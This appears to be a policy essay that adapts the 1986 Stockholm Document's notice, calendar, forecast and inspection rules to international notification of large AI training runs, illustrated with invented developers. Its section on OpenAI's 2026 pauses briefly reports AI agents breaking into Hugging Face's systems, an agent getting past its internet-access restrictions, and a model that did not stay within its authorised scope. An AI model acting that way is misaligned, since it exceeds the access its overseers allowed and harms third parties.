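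Naming the location would reveal less about the biggest clusters than about a smaller one like Larkfield's. Belfield argues that a one-gigawatt cluster only makes economic sense for training a leading model, so its purpose will be increasingly obvious anyway. That argument is less convincing for a site that switches between training and answering customers' questions.

Belfield's list also has items without a 1986 counterpart. One is the company's forecast of what the model will be able to do. A rival would want this more than anything else on the form, but couldn't check it, and the forecast would reveal the company's ambitions. Another is how the company protects its data centre and staff. Belfield would give the full details only to trusted recipients, since a rival could use them to break in. Naming the outside testers and stating how many weeks they will have with the model would be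 much less risky for the company.

Companies are also wary of describing their training data. Some have paid for data that competitors lack, and Belfield mentions the allegation that openness would reveal copyrighted material and help people sue. Asking companies only whether their data includes biological sequences avoids most of these problems and still covers the kind of data that governments fear most.

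### When a run starts

A developer could count the 42 days back from the reservation of the cluster, from the end of its small trial runs or from the first large job.

Reserving the chips is the earliest event. Erben and colleagues place this kind of planning 3 to 12 months before training, when a developer knows the most computation it could use but has only a vague idea of how much it will use. A rental contract is dated, which would help anyone checking. But developers reserve chips for all their work, and a company that owns its data centre may not sign a contract.

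Developers next do trial runs, training small versions of a model to choose its settings, typically two to six weeks before the main run. Nobody outside the company can see when these trials end, so a company could claim to be still experimenting long after the main run had begun.

The first large job is the best choice, and EU officials have already adopted something like it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with the "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general abilities. Smaller experiments may come before it and further training after it. A large job also leaves a record in the software that assigns work to the chips.

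A company could still call the first few weeks of training a test, so the definition needs a size limit. For example, a run could count as starting with the first job whose parameters the developer plans to carry into the finished model, or with any single job due to pass 10^25 FLOP, whichever comes first. Larkfield's cluster would reach that figure in about three days, which leaves plenty of room for real experiments.

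#### A run that stops and resumes

Chip failures often interrupt large runs. The software regularly saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, and training resumes from the latest one. A new notice for every restart would be pointless.

A long stop, unlike a short one, calls for a new message. Suppose Larkfield halts its run in April because early tests alarmed its engineers, fixes the problem and wants to continue in August. The dates in the notice are now wrong, and other governments may believe the model is finished. But making the company wait another 42 days would punish it for stopping, and the next company with alarming test results might carry on instead. A message on the day of the restart, giving the reason for the pause and the new end date, would be enough.

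#### A new phase on an old model

In October Larkfield decides to improve the finished model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. That is more than a fifth of the 3.1 × 10^26 already used, so under the rule suggested earlier the new phase needs a separate notice and counts as starting with its first job. The whole cluster could finish the work in about 20 days, so the 42-day wait would be about twice as long as the training.

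EU officials handle this case more loosely. Under the Commission's guidelines, later training by the same company does not create a new model. If a different company modifies the model, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives that company its own duties only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This is reasonable for a regulator that already has records on the model and can ask for updates. A rival government has only the notices, so it needs the lower threshold.

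#### A run that outgrows its plan

Larkfield plans a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the notice threshold of 10^26, and gives no notice. After three weeks the results are so good that it wants to continue to 1.4 × 10^26. The extended run would last about 40 days in all, so a 42-day wait would be longer than the training itself.

The Commission tells companies whose estimates fall below its threshold to keep tracking their actual and expected compute use, and to notify it once they know the total will exceed the threshold. *Article IV*, the clause on training in the 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. A government that discovered a run above the treaty's limits would have to report and halt it, and the run could resume only with approval from the treaty's central agency. The agency would also approve some small changes to the training procedure in advance,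 so that companies could make them without asking each time.

Halting every run that grows would be expensive, and notice isn't meant to stop anyone. But letting them continue freely would reward companies that always write 9 × 10^25 in their plans. The 1986 exception for alerts suggests a compromise.

For a run that already has a notice, the government could simply send a correction whenever the expected total moves by more than 30%, the margin of error that the Commission accepts in estimates. For Larkfield, this would mean a total above about 4 × 10^26 or below 2.2 × 10^26.

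### Runs begun without warning

Paragraph 32 of the Stockholm Document exempted alerts from the 42 days' notice. A state had to announce activities "carried out without advance notice to the troops involved" only when the troops began to move. A commander who wants to know how fast a division can leave its barracks can't tell 34 governments the date six weeks earlier, because the soldiers would hear of it. An army about to attack could also have described its first movements as an alert, but the 40,000-troop limit on activities not listed in the calendar reduced that risk.

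AI training has no equivalent of surprise drills for troops, and companies plan large runs well beforehand, as the preamble to the AI Act also notes. At present, a company that called a run of 10^26 FLOP unplanned would usually be concealing a plan. This may change, since a gigawatt site can perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days. A company with such a site could decide on a run and finish it within the same week.

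Two kinds of run seem to deserve an exception. One is an urgent repair to a model already in use, where waiting six weeks would leave users exposed to a dangerous flaw, although most repairs would need far less than 10^26 FLOP. The other is a run that grows larger than planned.

A cluster suddenly freed by another customer's cancellation does not justify an exception, because it is only a commercial opportunity and the company can use the chips for smaller jobs during the notice period. A run in response to a rival's notice or a political crisis is the worst candidate for an exception, because exempting it would suspend the rule when suspicion is highest.

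For the two that qualify, a government could send the notice, with the reason, on the day the company makes its decision. It could also copy the 1986 cap of 40,000 troops, which was about three times the notification threshold. The same ratio would limit the exception to runs of up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs would have to wait the full 42 days, and so would a company that had already used the exception for the same model.

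### Notice duties that already exist

*Article 52* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, gives companies two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when the company knows that it will.

The European deadline therefore runs forward from the time the company knows its training run will qualify, whereas the 1986 deadline was counted back from the start of the exercise. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies should estimate their total training compute before they begin the large pre-training run, and notify "without delay" if it is high enough. A company that completed its estimate the day before training could send its notification up to 13 days into the run, provided it had some reason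 for not doing so sooner. The Commission would learn of most large runs at about the time they began, with no guaranteed warning.

The notice requires less information than the 1986 Stockholm Document did. A company gives its estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explains how it reached it. The guidelines don't ask for dates, a site or phases, but they are more thorough about what to count. If a company trains on non-public text that another model generated, the total must include the computation used to generate it, even for text the company discarded. If it keeps the best ten of 100 samples, all 100 count. Larkfield would therefore report 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to Brussels and 3.1 × 10^26 on the invented form. This difference is a good reason for governments to agree on one definition before they compare notices.

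The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that don't comply, whereas the states in Stockholm faced no fines for a missing notice. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

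The duty also covers companies based outside the EU if they place their models on the European market, so American and Chinese developers that sell there must report their large runs to the same EU authority. This is the closest rule in force to cross-border notice, though neither the American nor the Chinese government learns about the other's companies through it.

The United States nearly adopted a scheme that gave more warning. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report ongoing and planned training above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, along with their security measures and safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly and extended them to activities planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the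 rule.

Quarterly reports would have given uneven warning. The department might have heard of a run five months ahead. But if a company decided on a run just after one report and began it before the next, the government would have learned of it only after it started. Belfield counts the order and the proposed rule among the requirements to share information before training. He also cites a voluntary promise by sixteen companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks "before and during training" and to give their home governments details too sensitive to publish.

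In the draft treaty, *Article IV* would make governments report every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the central agency before it began. Larger runs would be illegal. The report would include all the training code and an estimate of total computation, and the agency's staff would get supervised access to the training data. If the agency did not answer within 30 days, the government could treat the run as approved, but the agency could extend its review as often as it liked, subject to appeal. During the run, the agency could ask for checkpoints, and it could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

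These limits are far below the computation used in current training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the report that contains the treaty, puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would have banned both. Scher and colleagues defend the low figure, arguing that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model and that a limit set too high could be disastrous.

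| Rule | Applies to | Deadline | Recipient | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 42 days before the start | All other states | Size, place, dates and phases |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after the company knows | European Commission | Estimated FLOP and method |
| US proposal of 2024, never final | Above 10^26 FLOP | Every quarter, covering the next six months | Commerce Department | Planned and ongoing training |
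| *Article IV* | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Before the start, with 30 days for an answer | Central agency | Code, estimated FLOP and access to data |

*Article IV* would require far more information than the Stockholm form did, but other governments would see almost none of it. The agency would keep what it learned about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. This can work because the agency judges compliance, so a government has to trust the agency rather than its rival. In a system of notice alone, governments have to read the notices and judge for themselves.

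### Whether six weeks is the right length

Under the 1986 Stockholm Document, part of the 42 days was for arranging observer visits. If an exercise was large enough to require observers, the host sent the invitations with the notice, and the other states had 21 days to reply. That left the host about three weeks to arrange transport, maps and interpreters. The notice period also gave foreign military staffs time to compare the notice with what they could see.

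Forty-two days' notice is early for a developer, because most companies would still be choosing settings six weeks before training. Erben and colleagues think the best moment for notice is when the company commits its chips to the run, because by then it has reliable estimates and has spent little. Their study gives inconsistent figures for when this happens, from a few days to four weeks before training.

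If Larkfield settled its plans only two weeks before training, a strict rule would delay the run by four weeks. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would cost about $3 billion. If the chips last four years, four idle weeks would cost about $60 million. The real loss should be much smaller, since the company could use the cluster for experiments or for serving customers while it waited. But a competitor in a country without the rule would not have to wait.

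The obvious remedy is to send the notice in two stages. At 42 days the government would give the developer, the site, an approximate start date and a range for the total, such as 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. When the run began, it would send the complete form. Erben and colleagues recommend something similar for the EU, with a first notification before training and fuller ones when the run ends and when the model is final. But a government could announce a dozen tentative runs and carry out only two. It should therefore have to report cancellations as well, so that its rivals can see how many of the runs it announces never take place.

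A rival notified of a training run would have more than 42 days' warning. Neighbours of a military exercise had little more than that, but the danger from a training run comes from the finished model, so a rival would also have the length of the run. Larkfield's notice would arrive 117 days before the end of pre-training and 147 days before the finished model. Even notice on the first day of training would give 75 and 105 days. If a gigawatt site needed only three days, a rival would have almost no warning beyond the advance notice.

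Six weeks' notice therefore matters more the faster the run, and large runs are likely to get faster if data centres keep growing. Governments could instead set the deadline at, say, 60 days before the planned end of pre-training. Larkfield could then wait until the middle of March, two weeks after its run began, while the owner of the gigawatt site would have to write about eight weeks before starting. That would be fairer to the recipient, but it would require the earliest notice from the companies whose plans change fastest. A flat 42 days is simpler and probably good enough for a first agreement.

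The recipient could use the time to compare the notice with satellite pictures and earlier notices, and to ask about any discrepancies. Belfield expects a home government to do much more. Testing institutes could keep staff free for the end of training, cybersecurity agencies could prepare their defences, and schools and job centres could get ready for the new model. A rival government could do some of this, but it could only guess the model's abilities from the size of the run.

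The rival could also try to catch up. Six weeks is too short if it lacks the hardware, since planning the infrastructure for a large run takes 3 to 12 months. It is long enough to take an existing cluster off other work and bring forward a run already in preparation. A government that received the same information a year ahead would have time to order more chips.

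## Annual calendars and the two-year forecast

The Stockholm Document required states to share an annual calendar of the coming year's exercises and an earlier forecast of the largest ones. Paragraphs 55 to 58 set out the calendar. Paragraphs 59 to 62, headed "Constraining provisions", add the forecast and the document's only outright bans on exercises.

### What went into a calendar

By 15 November each year, every state sent the other 34 a list of the exercises it planned for the following year that were large enough to require 42 days' notice. The Stockholm Document's model entry gave the name and type of the exercise, its purpose, the states involved, the area, the level of command, the kinds of forces, the number and type of divisions, and the expected number of troops. The numbers of tanks and guns and the dates of each phase were not required until the 42-day notice.

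Each state gave the length of an exercise and a 14-day period in which it expected the exercise to begin, though some governments were more precise than others. SIPRI (1989), a yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compiles the calendars for 1989. A typical Soviet entry lists an exercise of five or six days starting between 1 and 14 February. Switzerland gave exact dates, 23 to 26 January, for an exercise called Feuerzange.

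A state had to report any change to a listed exercise by the time it sent the 42-day notice. It could also hold an exercise it had left out of the calendar, if it told the other states as soon as possible and in the same format. Under paragraph 62, states were asked to keep such additions "as few as possible".

In 1987 Romania stayed out of an exercise it had been due to join, and Switzerland cut all three of its listed exercises to below 13,000 troops. The previous yearbook, SIPRI (1988), describes such changes as routine. Governments also tolerated late notice. Austria gave three days' notice of an exercise in February and Yugoslavia gave a few weeks' notice of one in October, but no other government complained publicly.

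The two-year forecast required much less information than the annual calendar. A state gave preliminary information on the purpose, timing, length, area, size and participants of any exercise of more than 40,000 troops planned for the second year ahead.

The calendar gave between 47 days' and 13.5 months' warning, depending on when in the year an exercise took place, and the forecast gave between 13.5 and 25.5 months'. For a NATO exercise in September, the usual season, the calendar gave about 10 months' warning and the forecast about 22.

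### What the bans added

A state that only has to give notice can do anything it likes as long as the notice is on time. An army that wanted to mass 100,000 troops near a border in October could have announced a manoeuvre at the end of August, and its neighbours would have had no grounds for complaint. The forecast rule gave them grounds, because if the state had not forecast the manoeuvre by November two years earlier, holding it broke the agreement, whatever its purpose. The neighbours could check the forecast and didn't have to prove hostile intent.

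A government planning to invade under cover of an exercise would therefore have had to forecast the exercise more than a year ahead or break the rules openly. It could still have forecast a giant exercise every autumn until it wanted to use one as cover, but its neighbours would at least have known which fortnight to watch.

The bans were a compromise. Lachowski writes that the Eastern bloc had wanted limits on the size of exercises since the late 1970s, and that NATO opposed a Soviet idea of banning all manoeuvres above 40,000 to 60,000 troops. NATO held fewer exercises than the Warsaw Pact but much larger ones, so a cap would have restricted it more. The 1986 text set no limit on size and required only that states plan large exercises early. The United States disliked even the word "constraint", because it might restrict military flexibility.

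Later agreements did cap large exercises. The 1992 Vienna Document allowed each state one exercise above 40,000 troops every two years, and the 1999 version allowed one every three years. By the time states accepted these caps, they were holding few large exercises, and Lachowski thinks the caps had little practical value.

The bans seem to have had a gap for alerts. Their literal wording limited the size of alerts too, but in 1987 NATO held one in West Germany, Active Edge, with about 200,000 troops from six countries. SIPRI lists it among the exercises held without advance notice, and it was apparently one of four alerts that NATO members added to that year's calendar.

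NATO's legal argument may have been that the bans applied only to activities "subject to prior notification", and that an alert, which a state announces as it begins, isn't one. If other states accepted this reading, the ban on very large activities without advance forecasts didn't cover even very large alerts. None of the 19 governments that answered SIPRI's enquiry about 1987 was dissatisfied with how the rules had worked, but the Soviet Union didn't answer. A rule that lets urgent training runs start without the usual notice should state that the calendar bans still apply to them.

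### The calendars in use

The British government published its first calendar on 9 December 1986. According to Hansard (1987), a member of the House of Lords later asked whether Britain would hold naval exercises in 1987 on a similar scale. The government replied that it could not make a meaningful comparison because the thresholds counted only troops and tanks. The calendar listed the amphibious exercises that met the criteria, but not a large fleet at sea. A calendar of training runs would have a similar gap because it would omit the computation a company used to run its finished models.

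The Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) reported that governments had given notice of nearly 60 exercises for 1987, about a third of them large enough to require observers. SIPRI counted 47 in the calendars: 25 from the Warsaw Pact, 17 from NATO and five from neutral states. The newspaper's figure may include smaller exercises that governments announced voluntarily, or some joint exercises counted twice.

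The lower figure fits the rest of the record. Adding NATO's four alerts to the 47 planned exercises and subtracting the three Swiss exercises that shrank below the threshold gives 48, which is Lachowski's total for the year. But specialists disagreed even on the totals. For 1987 and 1988 together, Lachowski gives 47 Warsaw Pact exercises, while Blackwill and Legro counted 36.

The calendars soon became shorter. States listed 38 exercises for 1988 and held 39, then listed 31 for 1989 and held 27. Twenty of the 35 states planned no notifiable exercise of their own for 1989. From 1994, a state with no activity above 40,000 troops to forecast had to send a message saying so. Until then, a government that sent no forecast might have had no such plans or might have forgotten to report them.

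SIPRI found 17 forecasts, eight for 1988, five for 1989 and four for 1990, and 16 of them came from NATO states. The Soviet Union forecast a single exercise of more than 40,000 troops, for 1988. The calendar for that year listed what was apparently the same exercise at more than 45,000 troops, but the Soviet army held it with 21,000.

#### The exercise that outgrew its forecast

The calendars for 1988 and 1989 each listed only one exercise above 75,000 troops, the threshold for the two-year rule, and most of the soldiers in both exercises were American. The better documented is Certain Challenge, held in West Germany in September 1988. In December 1986 the United States forecast it at 60,000 to 75,000 troops. The 1988 calendar listed it at 97,000, and the exercise reached 128,500.

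The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia complained that West Germany had sent no forecast of an exercise above 75,000 troops on its soil. SIPRI sides with West Germany, because only a state whose own forces exceeded 40,000 had to send a forecast, and the United States had sent one. Both the United States and West Germany rejected the complaint at the CSCE's Vienna meeting.

The exercise was more than 70% larger than forecast. This broke no rule, because paragraph 60 banned exercises that had not been forecast, and an exercise forecast at 75,000 soldiers counted as forecast even if 128,500 took part. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 1989, when the American reinforcement exercise went into the calendar at 83,300 after a forecast of 50,000 to 75,000.

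The other forecasts for 1989 erred in the opposite direction. Comparing them with the calendar that followed a year later gives this picture:

| Exercise planned for 1989 | Forecast in 1987 | Calendar in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan Guard, United States in West Germany | 45,000–60,000 | 30,000 |
| Exercise linked to Reforger, United States in West Germany | 50,000–75,000 | 83,300 |
| West German army exercise | 55,000 | 39,000 |
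| Mehmetcik, Turkey | More than 40,000 | 34,000 |
| French exercise | 40,000 | 23,000 |

Four of the five had fallen below the size that required a forecast, partly because governments were cutting their exercises at the time. But the rules also gave planners a reason to forecast high. A general lost nothing by forecasting too many troops, but if he sent no forecast, he could not exceed 75,000 later. A forecast therefore worked partly as insurance, and a neighbour reading it learned, at best, the most that might happen.

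### A calendar of training runs for 2027

Suppose the United States and China agreed to exchange calendars of training runs, with a lowest threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the thresholds kept the proportions of those from 1986 (13,000, 40,000 and 75,000 troops), the other two would be 3.1 × 10^26 and 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Each government would send its list for 2027 by 15 November 2026. The table below merges the two lists, using invented developers.

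| No. | Developer | Model | Site | Start between | Length | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yunmen, China | General language model | Inner Mongolia | 11–24 January | 60 days | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | Harrow Point, US | General language model | Texas | 1–14 February | 90 days | 7 × 10^26 |
| 3 | Larkfield, US | General language model | Ohio | 5–18 April | 70 days | 2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | Shuilin, China | Language and video model | Guizhou | 3–16 May | 45 days | 4 × 10^26 |
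| 5 | Tessary, US | Model of DNA and proteins | Massachusetts | 7–20 June | 20 days | 2 × 10^23 |
| 6 | Harrow Point, US | Reinforcement learning on the model from run 2 | Texas | 6–19 September | 26 days | 2 × 10^26 |
| 7 | State laboratory, China | General language model | Gansu | 18–31 October | 80 days | 6.5 × 10^26 |

Runs 1, 3 and 6 are small enough that a government could leave them out and add them during the year. Run 4 is above the middle threshold, so if China left it out, Shuilin could not start it in 2027. Runs 2 and 7 are above the top threshold, so both governments should also have forecast them by 15 November 2025. Run 5 is far smaller than the others and is listed because of the lower threshold for biological sequences.

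Officials in Washington would learn eleven months in advance that a Chinese state laboratory planned a run almost as large as the biggest American one. They would probably first ask what the run was for, and they would have time to ask more than once. Both governments could also add up the computation on the two lists, about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP for the United States and 1.2 × 10^27 for China.

Larkfield's entry is out of date by January, when the company gives notice of a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP starting on 1 March. This is allowed because the run is already in the calendar and the company reports the change in its notice. If the run had grown to 7 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have crossed the top threshold without a forecast. The next forecast, due in November 2027, would cover runs in 2029, so Larkfield would have to shrink the run or wait nearly two years.

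Now suppose another American developer announces in June that it will start a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in August. The run would comply with a rule requiring 42 days' notice but violate the calendar rule. Chinese officials could establish the violation by comparing the announcement with the calendar, without knowing anything about the model. This is the strongest argument for copying the bans, because a run ordered during a crisis or in response to a rival's progress would have to wait for the next calendar or openly break the agreement.

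The strongest argument against banning large runs that were not forecast is that it would slow down newcomers more than leaders. Armies repeat their large exercises every year or two, so a general who misses a deadline can usually meet the next one. But a company founded in December 2026 could not legally start a run above 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP until January 2029, and established developers with a standing entry in every forecast would be protected from its competition in the meantime.

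Leading developers would over-declare, as NATO planners apparently did. Listing a run takes a few hours of work, and leaving it out could delay a company by two years. Every large developer would therefore list one enormous run per year and decide later whether to do it, so the calendar would show ambitions rather than plans. Two changes to the 1986 rules would help. A listing could cover a run only up to the highest figure in its entry, plus a margin such as the 30% suggested for notices. Under that rule, the 128,500 troops in Certain Challenge would have been a violation. Each new calendar could also show what became of every run in the last one, so that readers could see which companies habitually list runs they don't carry out.

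Companies would also be disclosing their plans much earlier than under a 42-day notice. The 1986 calendars contained little that needed to be secret, and governments gave most of them to SIPRI, which published the combined list. But a developer's schedule for the next thirteen months would be very useful to its competitors. Until the notice was due, the calendar could omit the company's name and list only the entry number, the country and a size range. That would work for a country with many developers, but most readers could easily guess who owned the largest site in Texas.

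### A top threshold that keeps moving

The forecast has a more basic difficulty, which is that the largest training runs grow too fast for it. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, the warning times of 1986 correspond to these changes in the size of the largest run:

| Message | Warning | Growth of the largest run in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 42 days | 1.2 times |
| Calendar | 1.5 to 13.5 months | 1.2 to 6 times |
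| Forecast | 13.5 to 25.5 months | 6 to 31 times |

A company whose largest run today is at the lowest threshold will, if it keeps pace with this growth, reach the top threshold in about 13 months, but the forecast rule requires at least thirteen and a half months' warning. The company would therefore have to forecast a run nearly six times larger than any it had done. A company already slightly above the lowest threshold would miss the deadline before it knew that it had to give notice.

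The largest training run grows 25-fold in two years. If it started at 10^26 FLOP, it would reach 2.5 × 10^27, more than four times the top threshold of 5.8 × 10^26. A threshold meant for rare, very large runs would by then cover ordinary commercial work. It already does at today's largest sites, because a gigawatt data centre used only for training could pass it in about 17 days. In 1986, the top threshold was a sensible definition of a very large military exercise. The exercises Certain Challenge and Active Edge were 1.7 and about 2.7 times as large as that threshold, and armies were not growing fivefold a year.

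The forecasts would also be very imprecise. Over 25 and a half months, the size of a run would increase about 10 times if it grew threefold a year and about 62 times if it grew sevenfold. A developer unsure which rate to expect could honestly give only a range whose top was six times its bottom. The error in the forecast for Certain Challenge was small by comparison.

One remedy is to define the top tier relative to past runs. Governments could require a forecast for any run more than ten times the size of the largest one declared by the forecast date. If the largest run declared by 15 November 2026 were 10^27 FLOP, the forecast for 2028 would cover runs above 10^28. On the current trend, the biggest run would pass that mark around April 2028, so record-breaking runs in the rest of the year would need a forecast. Earlier runs would need one only if somebody's runs were growing faster than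 the trend. This rule would catch a sudden leap beyond anything seen so far, which is presumably what a rival fears most.

The tenfold threshold depends on a guess about growth, though. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the largest run would not pass the threshold until the end of 2028, and the forecast would be almost empty. If growth sped up, the forecast would fill with routine runs. The rule also measures every company against the leader. A company that went from a tenth of the leader's size to equal size would not owe a forecast for that tenfold increase, even if it were the company its rivals were watching.

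### Forecasting buildings instead of runs

The figures in that example suggest a different kind of forecast. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly 946,000 H100-equivalent chips, which would need about ten months at 40% of top speed to complete a run of 10^28 FLOP. A developer that wants to finish such a run within three months in 2028 needs three times as much power, and will probably have to build that capacity beforehand.

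Companies plan a training run 3 to 12 months ahead, but they know about new data centres much earlier because a large site needs land, permits, grid connections or gas turbines, and cooling. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that sites would take between about one and four years to go from the start of construction to a full gigawatt, depending on the site. The two-year forecast period in the Stockholm Document falls within that range. Governments could therefore ask for a two-year forecast of new or enlarged data centres above, say, 100 megawatts, giving the location, the operator and the power expected by certain dates.

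A rival could use the forecast to calculate an upper limit on training. A gigawatt site running at 40% of top speed performs at most about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, and more energy-efficient chips would raise that figure. The forecast would also be easier to check than any statement about a run, because a construction site of this size is visible in satellite images. Much of the information is already public.

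The main risk is that a company could have a large new site running before it appeared in any forecast. xAI says it needed only 122 days to bring its first Memphis cluster into operation in 2024, partly because it moved into an empty factory, and a company could repeat this at a larger scale. To prevent such gaps, the duty to report could begin when the company signs a contract for power instead of when it breaks ground. A developer that bought a half-finished site would still find it hard to avoid a violation, and a ban on using unforecast buildings would leave billions of dollars of equipment idle.

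A forecast of data-centre construction could replace the long-range forecast of training runs, which nobody could fill in honestly. Governments would still need the calendar, because a forecast of buildings can't show what happens inside them. They would then exchange plans for data centres two years ahead, calendars of runs for the nearer future, and a notice for each run.

The calendar might have to cover less than a year. Planning a run takes 3 to 12 months, so a developer filling in the list in November will often not have decided on its runs for the following autumn. Two calendars a year, one due on 15 November for January to June and one on 15 May for July to December, would give between one and a half and seven and a half months' warning. A company that missed a deadline would lose months instead of a year, so the ban would be easier to accept and companies would have less reason to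 list runs they don't expect to carry out.

### OpenAI's changes of plan in 2026

The events of 2026 offer a realistic test of such a calendar. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Axios reported that month, OpenAI said it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning meant for deployed versions of its latest models. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold, and the company restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

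OpenAI hasn't published the size of either piece of work, so outsiders can't tell which threshold they would have crossed. If both had needed a calendar entry, the two-week pause would have mattered little, because a delay before the start could have fitted inside the 14-day window and a delay during a run would have moved only its end date. The 1986 rules had no standard message for changes made after the notice was sent. The host told visiting observers about any changes at the start of their programme, so states that sent no observers might not have heard. A calendar for AI would need a short correction notice that goes to everyone.

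The hold on the larger run is a harder case because OpenAI did not know on 18 August when it would end. If the decision to go ahead had started a new 42-day notice period, the restart would have moved from 28 August to 9 October, a six-week delay for a company that had stopped to improve its safeguards. The 1986 wording avoids this by requiring notice "42 days or more in advance", so a run that starts later than announced has had longer notice, and only an earlier start would break the rule. The government would still have to say that the announced date had passed without a start, or its rival might assume that the run was under way.

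In September OpenAI paused much more. After an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. A calendar for 2027 would be due on 15 November 2026. If the pause lasted until then, the company would have to enter dates for runs that depended on solving a safety problem. It would probably enter all of them, with the earliest dates it could imagine, because any run it left out might be barred for the whole year. The rule could let a government enter a condition instead of a date, such as "not before the new safeguards are in place", and give the dates in the notice.

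Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This was probably the year's most important change of plan for a worried rival, but a calendar of training runs would not have shown it, because the company cancelled a release and not a run. The model still exists on OpenAI's computers. A foreign government that had seen only the calendar would have known that a large run had ended, and might have concluded from the missing product that the company was keeping a powerful model for secret use. Press reports explained the decision, but in a more closed country there might have been no explanation. The next calendar could close part of this gap by listing whether each finished model was released, in internal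 use or shelved, though this would ask governments for information that the 1986 states never had to give about their armies.

Runs postponed from one year to the next would need their own rule. Suppose the calendar lists a run above 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for December 2027, but on 1 December the developer finds a problem and wants to delay the start until February. The 2028 calendar, issued two weeks earlier, does not include the run, so a literal copy of the 1986 ban would prevent the developer from starting it until January 2029. The developer would then be tempted to ignore the problem and begin on time. Governments could prevent this by letting a run postponed for safety reasons keep its place in the calendar for another twelve months, as long as its size does not increase.

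## Observers and inspections

Under the 1986 Stockholm Document, states could check the notices and calendars they received by sending observers and inspectors. In the version published by the U.S. Department of State, paragraphs 38 to 54 cover observers and paragraphs 65 to 98 cover inspectors.

| | Observers | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for coming | An announced exercise of 17,000 troops or more | Another state's doubt about compliance |
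| Warning to the host | Acceptance within 21 days of the invitation | 36 hours from request to entry |
| Number of people | Up to two from each state | Up to four, all from one state |
| Length of stay | As long as the exercise stays above the threshold | 48 hours after reaching the area |
| Who decides what they see | The host | The inspecting state, within an area it names |
| Equipment | The host's, and their own binoculars if the host approves them | Their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones |
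| Closed to them | Restricted locations and defence sites | Sensitive points, defence installations, and ships, vehicles and aircraft |
| Report | No common report | A copy to every participating state |

A host had to be ready for as many as 68 observers. Each invited state chose its own observers, who could be soldiers, civilians or staff from its embassy in the host country. The host had to treat observers from allied and rival states equally.

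The host collected the observers, housed them, guided them around the area and briefed them every day. It had to show them the major combat units and, "whenever possible", let them visit some units and talk with commanders and soldiers. The map it gave them could be as coarse as 1:500,000, or five kilometres to the centimetre. Under paragraph 53, these arrangements were meant to let observers confirm that the exercise was "non-threatening in character" and matched the notice.

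Inspectors had stronger rights. The state requesting an inspection had to give its reasons, but the other state could not refuse or delay the inspection by disputing them. It had to agree within 24 hours unless it had already received three inspections that year, or one from the requesting state. The team could inspect from the ground, the air or both, with escorts from the host country. The host could close some areas but had to keep them few and small, and it could not use them to prevent an inspection.

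Under a statement annexed to the document, states would not use their alliances to get around the inspection system, in particular the annual limit of three inspections. The statement gives no example, but a state's allies could have used up its quota with harmless inspections early in the year.

### The visits of 1987

Between April and October 1987, about 30 NATO staff officers observed nine Warsaw Pact exercises, and about 40 Warsaw Pact officers observed eight NATO exercises, according to the Los Angeles Times. In Hansard (1988), the British defence minister Ian Stewart gives totals of eight Warsaw Pact and nine NATO exercises for the whole year. The newspaper's report appeared while Warsaw Pact officers were in Britain for another amphibious exercise, which would explain the extra NATO exercise in Stewart's total. The difference between the two Warsaw Pact totals is unexplained.

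A West German officer on NATO's military committee told the newspaper that, as he had expected, the visits had taught NATO little it did not already know about Warsaw Pact forces. He cared more that the other side had kept to the terms without arguments and that observers had received the access the rules promised.

How much the observers saw depended on the host. Polish officers were the most cooperative, while the Soviet army did only what the Stockholm Document required, pointing out its command posts without letting anyone in. NATO took its guests inside command posts for map briefings but kept them out of communications installations and permanent bases. Observers also noticed things that satellites would have missed. West German officers reported that Warsaw Pact units followed a fixed plan, whereas NATO expected unit commanders to make their own decisions during the exercise.

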